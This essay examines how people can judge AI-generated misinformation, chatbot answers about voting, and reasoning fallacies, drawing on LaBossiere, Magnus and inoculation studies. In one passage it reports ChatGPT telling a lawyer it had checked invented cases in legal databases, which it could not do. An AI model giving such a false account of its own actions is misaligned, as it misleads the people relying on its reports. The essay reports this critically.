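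Some experimental evidence indirectly supports looking things up over being generally wary. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. A warning meant to discredit AI as a source lowered trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. In the second experiment, debunking the article did reduce its influence, and combining the debunking with the warning eliminated it.

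The researchers gave participants the correction, so these experiments didn't test lateral reading. But lateral readers are mostly looking for such corrections, and the results suggest that finding one would help. They also suggest why lateral reading fails on the evening before an election, when nobody has written the correction yet.

In another randomized experiment, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call online news false. The researchers used signal detection analysis, which measures people's ability to tell true news from false separately from their tendency to answer "false", and found that this ability had not improved. LaBossiere says awareness of the technology is essential for dealing with deepfakes. He may be right, but in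 this experiment awareness alone only made people more suspicious.

### Chatbots as sources

The voter might ask a chatbot when the polls close instead of calling the elections office. LaBossiere once tested ChatGPT by asking for his own biography. He says a person could have put together an accurate one in a few minutes with Google, but ChatGPT produced a false one that made him sound much more impressive. In the same discussion, he endorses the linguist Emily Bender's description of text generators as "stochastic parrots", programs that string together likely words without understanding them.

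These early observations are a poor guide to what the models can do now. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of scientific research tasks and second on a test of physics reasoning. But chatbots still get ordinary facts about voting wrong surprisingly often.

In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports on a study of seven AI services before the November midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

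The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, got a similar result. Its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 29% of the answers to generic English questions as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% as misleading enough that they could affect someone's ability to vote. One chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late.

LaBossiere's tests are awkward to apply to a chatbot. It has no education or position, so the nearest thing to expertise is its record of right and wrong answers. Even a good record doesn't show whether it will guess when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra to be the second most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also has a separate score for avoiding wrong guesses. In its overall ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test twice the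 weight of avoiding wrong guesses, so a model can rank highly while guessing a lot. For someone checking polling hours, a slightly less accurate model that declines to answer when it is unsure would be the better source.

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority. Trusting someone's testimony means assuming that they know what they are talking about and are sincere. A chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can be neither knowledgeable nor sincere. Magnus calls its output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

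One objection is that language models can represent the world. Researchers trained a GPT model on records of the board game Othello and found evidence that it tracked the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training mixes such records with everything else people have written, including criticism of Shakespeare's *Othello*, so other associations can always cause errors. That reply looks weaker now that models do well on research tasks. Sincerity also can't be essential to this kind of trust, because Magnus believes an online store's website when it shows that a product is out of stock. The user's trust should depend instead on how often the answers are right and whether there is any way to recognize the wrong ones.

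Magnus's paper holds up better on recognizing wrong answers, though its examples come from 2023. People often take a fluent, expert style as a sign of knowledge because humans usually pick up the style while learning the subject, but chatbots can produce the style without the knowledge. Judging a response by its content works only for rejecting absurd answers. People normally signal when they are speculating, but a chatbot may state a guess as confidently as a fact.

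Another approach is to test a source on something you already know, as LaBossiere did with his biography test, which ChatGPT failed. But a right answer is little reason to trust the source on other topics. Magnus got fairly good answers from ChatGPT about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, then invented ones about a related thesis that appears in only a handful of papers.

There is also evidence that readers find false AI text convincing. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, combined 60 experimental effects from 24 publications, covering 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, both of the IPIE, write that people now often rate false machine-written text as more credible than true information. People have meanwhile become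 more skeptical of deepfakes. Most of the studies used fixed passages of text, and conversations with chatbots seem to be more persuasive, so the real effect may be larger. But the participants were overwhelmingly American or Western European, and people may behave differently in an experiment than when scrolling through a feed.

Valenzuela and Herasimenka call the growing skepticism about images useful. That depends on whether people have also become more skeptical of genuine images, as the people who watched the explainer videos did of genuine news. The IPIE found that the most reliable remedy was to give people information before they see a falsehood, such as a reminder that AI systems make errors. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. But if true claims lost as much credibility, readers would be no better at telling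 them from false ones.

Asking the same chatbot again, or a second one, adds little. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real, and it replied that it had checked them in legal databases, which it could not do. Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources as well should bother with the chatbot. There is more reason to now, because current chatbots link to web pages. Gardner describes a study that counted about 1.6 million citations in roughly 152,000 answers. A voter can use the chatbot to find the county's page, then read the page and apply LaBossiere's tests to the elections office rather than to the chatbot.

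This works less well in Spanish. In the same study, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish.

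## The reasoning errors that fakes exploit

Knowing how to check a source doesn't help people who are too pleased or too frightened by a story to check it. LaBossiere describes two errors of this kind, wishful thinking and "fearful or hateful thinking". In an essay on terrorism he adds misleading vividness, the spotlight fallacy, and appeals to fear and anger. He doesn't apply any of these to AI, so the fakes below are invented examples, except for a picture of Donald Trump with a walker.

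### Wishes, fears and anger

Wishful thinking is concluding that a claim is true because you want it to be true, or false because you want it to be false. In LaBossiere's example, someone who hates Trump accepts any bad story about him, and Trump's fans accept any good one. An AI-made recording of a candidate mocking their own voters would appeal to the candidate's opponents in the same way. The defense is to ask whether you have any reason to believe the claim other than wanting it to be true. LaBossiere says he has to do this himself with bad news about Trump.

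A picture can be fake even when there is such a reason. Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice* describes an image of Trump using a walker, supposedly leaked just after he signed an order on AI regulation. The writer thought briefly about Trump's hypocrisy in criticizing Joe Biden's health, then scrolled on. Credible reports over the previous year had mentioned Trump's bruised hand and swollen ankles, so the image was plausible regardless of what the writer wanted to believe. LaBossiere's question wouldn't have exposed this fake, though asking who had leaked the image might have.

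People also believe things they would hate to be true. LaBossiere gives the example of Americans who fear that migrants will eat cats and dogs. They presumably wish the story were false, but believe it because it matches their fear and hatred. A fake doorbell video of a stranger carrying off a dog would fool the same people. He advises noticing how a claim makes you feel and being extra careful if the feeling is fear or hatred. He says a story that seems designed to provoke you has a decent chance of being fake, though it may be true. Genuine reports of wars and murders are frightening too, so the feeling is a reason to check a story but not to reject it.

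In an appeal to fear, someone offers something frightening in place of evidence, and in an appeal to anger, something infuriating. Suppose a campaign runs an ad with AI-generated images of a burning city and warns that the other candidate will bring this. Labeling the images as AI-generated would correct very little, because the campaign never claimed the fire was real. Viewers should ask whether the images are evidence about the candidate's policies, and they are not. But LaBossiere points out that frightening things can also be evidence. A genuine video of a river flooding your street is frightening and also a good reason to leave.

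### Mistakes about how often things happen

Misleading vividness is overestimating how likely something is because it is dramatic, and the spotlight fallacy is doing so because you hear about it a lot. LaBossiere thinks coverage of terrorism causes both. Terrorist attacks are very rare in the West but get relentless coverage, far more than driving, smoking and drinking, which are much more likely to kill an American.

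One AI-generated video of a subway stabbing could make riders overestimate the danger because it is vivid, and fifty duller clips of thefts could do the same because there are so many. Viewers can correct for this by looking up how often such crimes happen. They can do so even if they never find out that the clips are fake, since a few real clips would be equally poor evidence of the crime rate.

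The spotlight fallacy can also make people too skeptical. Someone who reads about deepfakes every day may overestimate how many of the videos they see are fake, and then believe a politician who falsely claims that an incriminating video is a deepfake.

LaBossiere's *42 Fallacies* has entries on misleading vividness, the spotlight fallacy and the appeal to fear. It has no separate entry on the appeal to anger, which fits under its broader entry on appeals to emotion. It has no entry on wishful thinking either, but in the later *110 Fallacies* LaBossiere classes it as a version of the appeal to the consequences of a belief, which *42 Fallacies* includes. Neither book lists "fearful or hateful thinking" in its contents.

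### Why people believed Pizzagate

Edgar Welch believed the Pizzagate story strongly enough to go to the pizzeria with a gun to investigate. There was gunfire but nobody was hurt, and he surrendered after finding no child sex ring. According to the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, conspiracy theorists had besieged the restaurant with accusations for weeks. By then the New York Times, the Washington Post and Snopes had all debunked the story.

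LaBossiere rejects the explanation that believers were stupid, since fake news fools intelligent people of all political views. Absurd-sounding accusations against famous people have sometimes turned out to be true, which he considers one good reason to take the story seriously. But believers should also have considered how unlikely it was that Hillary Clinton would run a sex ring from the basement of a pizzeria, especially since the pizzeria has no basement. People who already disliked her were inclined to believe it anyway.

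He gives four reasons why stories like this convince people. One is that people tend to believe what they hear many times, especially from several sources. Checking several sources is normally good practice, but several fake sites with the same story only seem to confirm it. AI makes this much easier, because one person can now produce a hundred differently worded versions of a story for a hundred sites.

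The number of sites carrying a story matters less than whether they are independent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a site would certainly carry the story if it were true, and would carry it 1 time in 10 if it were false. Each independent site with the story then multiplies the odds that it is true by 10, so three multiply the odds by 1,000. If one person runs all three and always posts the same stories on them, together they multiply the odds by only 10. Readers who can't tell who runs the sites don't know whether to multiply by 10 or by 1,000.

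Fake sites also defend their stories by attacking the credibility of real news organizations and answering debunking articles point by point. LaBossiere notes that readers may assume nobody would go to so much trouble unless the story were true. This was always a weak reason to believe a story, and it is weaker now that a chatbot can write a detailed rebuttal of anything in seconds.

Supporters on social media, some of them invented, add to the illusion. AI can give an invented supporter a face and a posting history, and can answer critics all day. LaBossiere suggests researching a story's defenders, but warns that fake defenders don't prove that the story is fake. Someone could invent a radical liberal source to defend a true story so that conservatives would reject it, and AI makes this easier too.

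The remaining reason is that sustained attacks on the press, mostly from the American right, have left many people unwilling to believe a debunking. AI probably matters least here. It can write more attacks, but the existing ones got much of their force from the prominent politicians who repeated them. LaBossiere agrees that bias is a legitimate reason to doubt a source, but says the doubt should be in proportion to the evidence of bias. Many people instead reject whatever the mainstream media report.

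### Repetition and belief

Psychologists call the effect of repetition on belief the illusory truth effect. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that people rated false statements as truer if they had read them before, even when they knew the correct answer. One example was the statement that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019) that the effect also occurs with implausible claims. A small increase in perceived truth won't make most people believe something absurd, but it could matter for a claim they were already unsure about.

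This is a problem for LaBossiere's advice to compare claims with background information, since people can have the right information and not use it. He gives better advice when he recommends asking whether there is any evidence for a claim besides having heard it many times. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) tested something similar in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*. When people judged whether statements were true on first reading them, repetition no longer made the false ones seem truer later, at least when people knew enough to spot the error. So it seems best to ask the question the first time a story appears, though most people scrolling through a feed aren't judging whether what they see is true.

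### When the source matters

LaBossiere's advice about sources seems to conflict with his list of fallacies. The list includes the ad hominem and the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. In one of his examples, Amazon says that workers are better off without unions, and someone replies that the claim must be wrong because Amazon made it. But LaBossiere also advises readers to consider whether a source is biased when they check news, and Amazon obviously has an interest in the matter.

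LaBossiere resolves part of this by making an exception for good arguments from authority. He adds that considering something's origin is a mistake only if you consider nothing else. Leiter Reports' *The “logical fallacy” poster*, a blog post about a popular chart of fallacies, explains more clearly that facts about a person can't show whether what they say is true, but can show whether the person is a reliable source, and so whether their saying it is a reason to believe it.

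Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains when such facts are relevant by treating the ad hominem as an argument from authority in reverse. We rely on people's word when we think they are competent, sincere and fair. Evidence that they lack one of these qualities is therefore a good reason not to rely on their word, but an unrelated fact, such as a bad haircut, is not.

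Suppose a tobacco company argues that smuggling rose in five states after they raised cigarette taxes, so it will rise in a sixth. The company's record is a good reason not to take its word about the five states, but it doesn't affect whether those cases, if real, support the conclusion. Readers who confirm the figures in public statistics don't need to trust the company about them, though they should still check whether it left out states where smuggling fell. If they can't check anything, they should ignore the company's testimony and keep the view they had before, rather than conclude that smuggling will fall.

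The same distinction applies to dismissing something because AI wrote it. After Puchner, in *Words, words, words*, published an essay about AI and the humanities, several readers who hated it claimed that AI had written it. Puchner calls this the "ad machinam fallacy", a new kind of ad hominem. He is right that dismissing the essay's arguments this way is a fallacy, because readers can judge them without knowing who or what wrote them. But AI authorship matters a great deal when readers have to rely on the author's word. A chatbot's eyewitness account of a protest is worthless as testimony, because the chatbot wasn't there.

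Aikin also explains why such an accusation might work even though it is a bad argument. Personal attacks make a discussion unpleasant to continue, so the target may give up without being persuaded. Anyone listening also learns that they could be attacked next. An accusation of using AI is also hard to disprove, since writers can rarely show that they didn't use it.

Origin matters even more with a deepfake. Once someone shows that no camera or microphone recorded the event, the recording is worthless as evidence, so rejecting it is not a fallacy. A viewer who then concludes that the event never happened commits the genetic fallacy. If a video of a mayor taking a bribe turns out to be a deepfake, the video is no reason to think the mayor is guilty, but bank records might still be. A corrupt mayor could even benefit from a clumsy fake of a real crime, because viewers who spot the fake may decide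 that the crime never happened.

### Should anyone teach a list of fallacies?

Hitchcock (2017), in *Postscript (on fallacies)*, argues that critical thinking courses should introduce fallacies while teaching students how to think well, rather than be structured around a list of them. He would include confirmation bias and jumping to conclusions, which describe the mistake of accepting a deepfake one wants to believe better than many traditional fallacies do. He also denies that ad hominem appeals are fallacies, and would cover personal attacks when teaching students how to find good sources.

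Fakes make this objection stronger, since looking for fallacies won't expose a false premise like the one in the fake message about voting hours. A list of fallacies can also make people worse at arguing if they use it mainly to label their opponents' arguments.

The best reply is that LaBossiere already does much of what Hitchcock recommends. His essay on checking claims follows the three-step procedure and discusses wishful thinking at the step where it causes errors. The fallacy books work better as references to use alongside that procedure. But this is a better defense of his teaching than of *42 Fallacies*, whose readers get the list without the procedure. He and Hitchcock also still disagree about the ad hominem, which LaBossiere considers fallacious because of its pattern. Aikin's account of the ad hominem is better than either of theirs, since it explains why some personal criticisms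 are relevant and others aren't.

### Trials of teaching people to spot manipulation

Researchers have tested a short version of this kind of teaching, which they call inoculation because it shows people a weak dose of a manipulative technique in advance. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dilemmas, scapegoating and ad hominem attacks. Three of these are close to entries in *42 Fallacies*. In six randomized experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made people better at recognizing the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

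The researchers then ran the videos as YouTube ads in a field study of 22,632 users. Within a day, viewers answered a question about which technique a headline used, and the videos improved recognition by about 5% on average. The effect is small, but the videos are cheap to show to millions of people. The YouTube question didn't measure whether viewers had also become more suspicious of honest headlines. The earlier experiments are more informative about this because they included neutral posts as well as manipulative ones.

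*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people, which found that inoculation by text or video could still work after a month. The effects of games that teach the same techniques seemed to fade faster, and reminders slowed the decline.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people distrust true content. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed earlier studies of the games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any news false, as happened with the videos explaining ChatGPT and Midjourney. However, a later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable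 news from unreliable news without making them more distrustful overall. The meta-analysis deserves more weight because it covers more experiments, but those experiments mostly tested headlines and posts. A deepfake that shows a calm official giving the wrong closing time uses none of the five techniques, so there is little reason to expect the videos to help people spot it.
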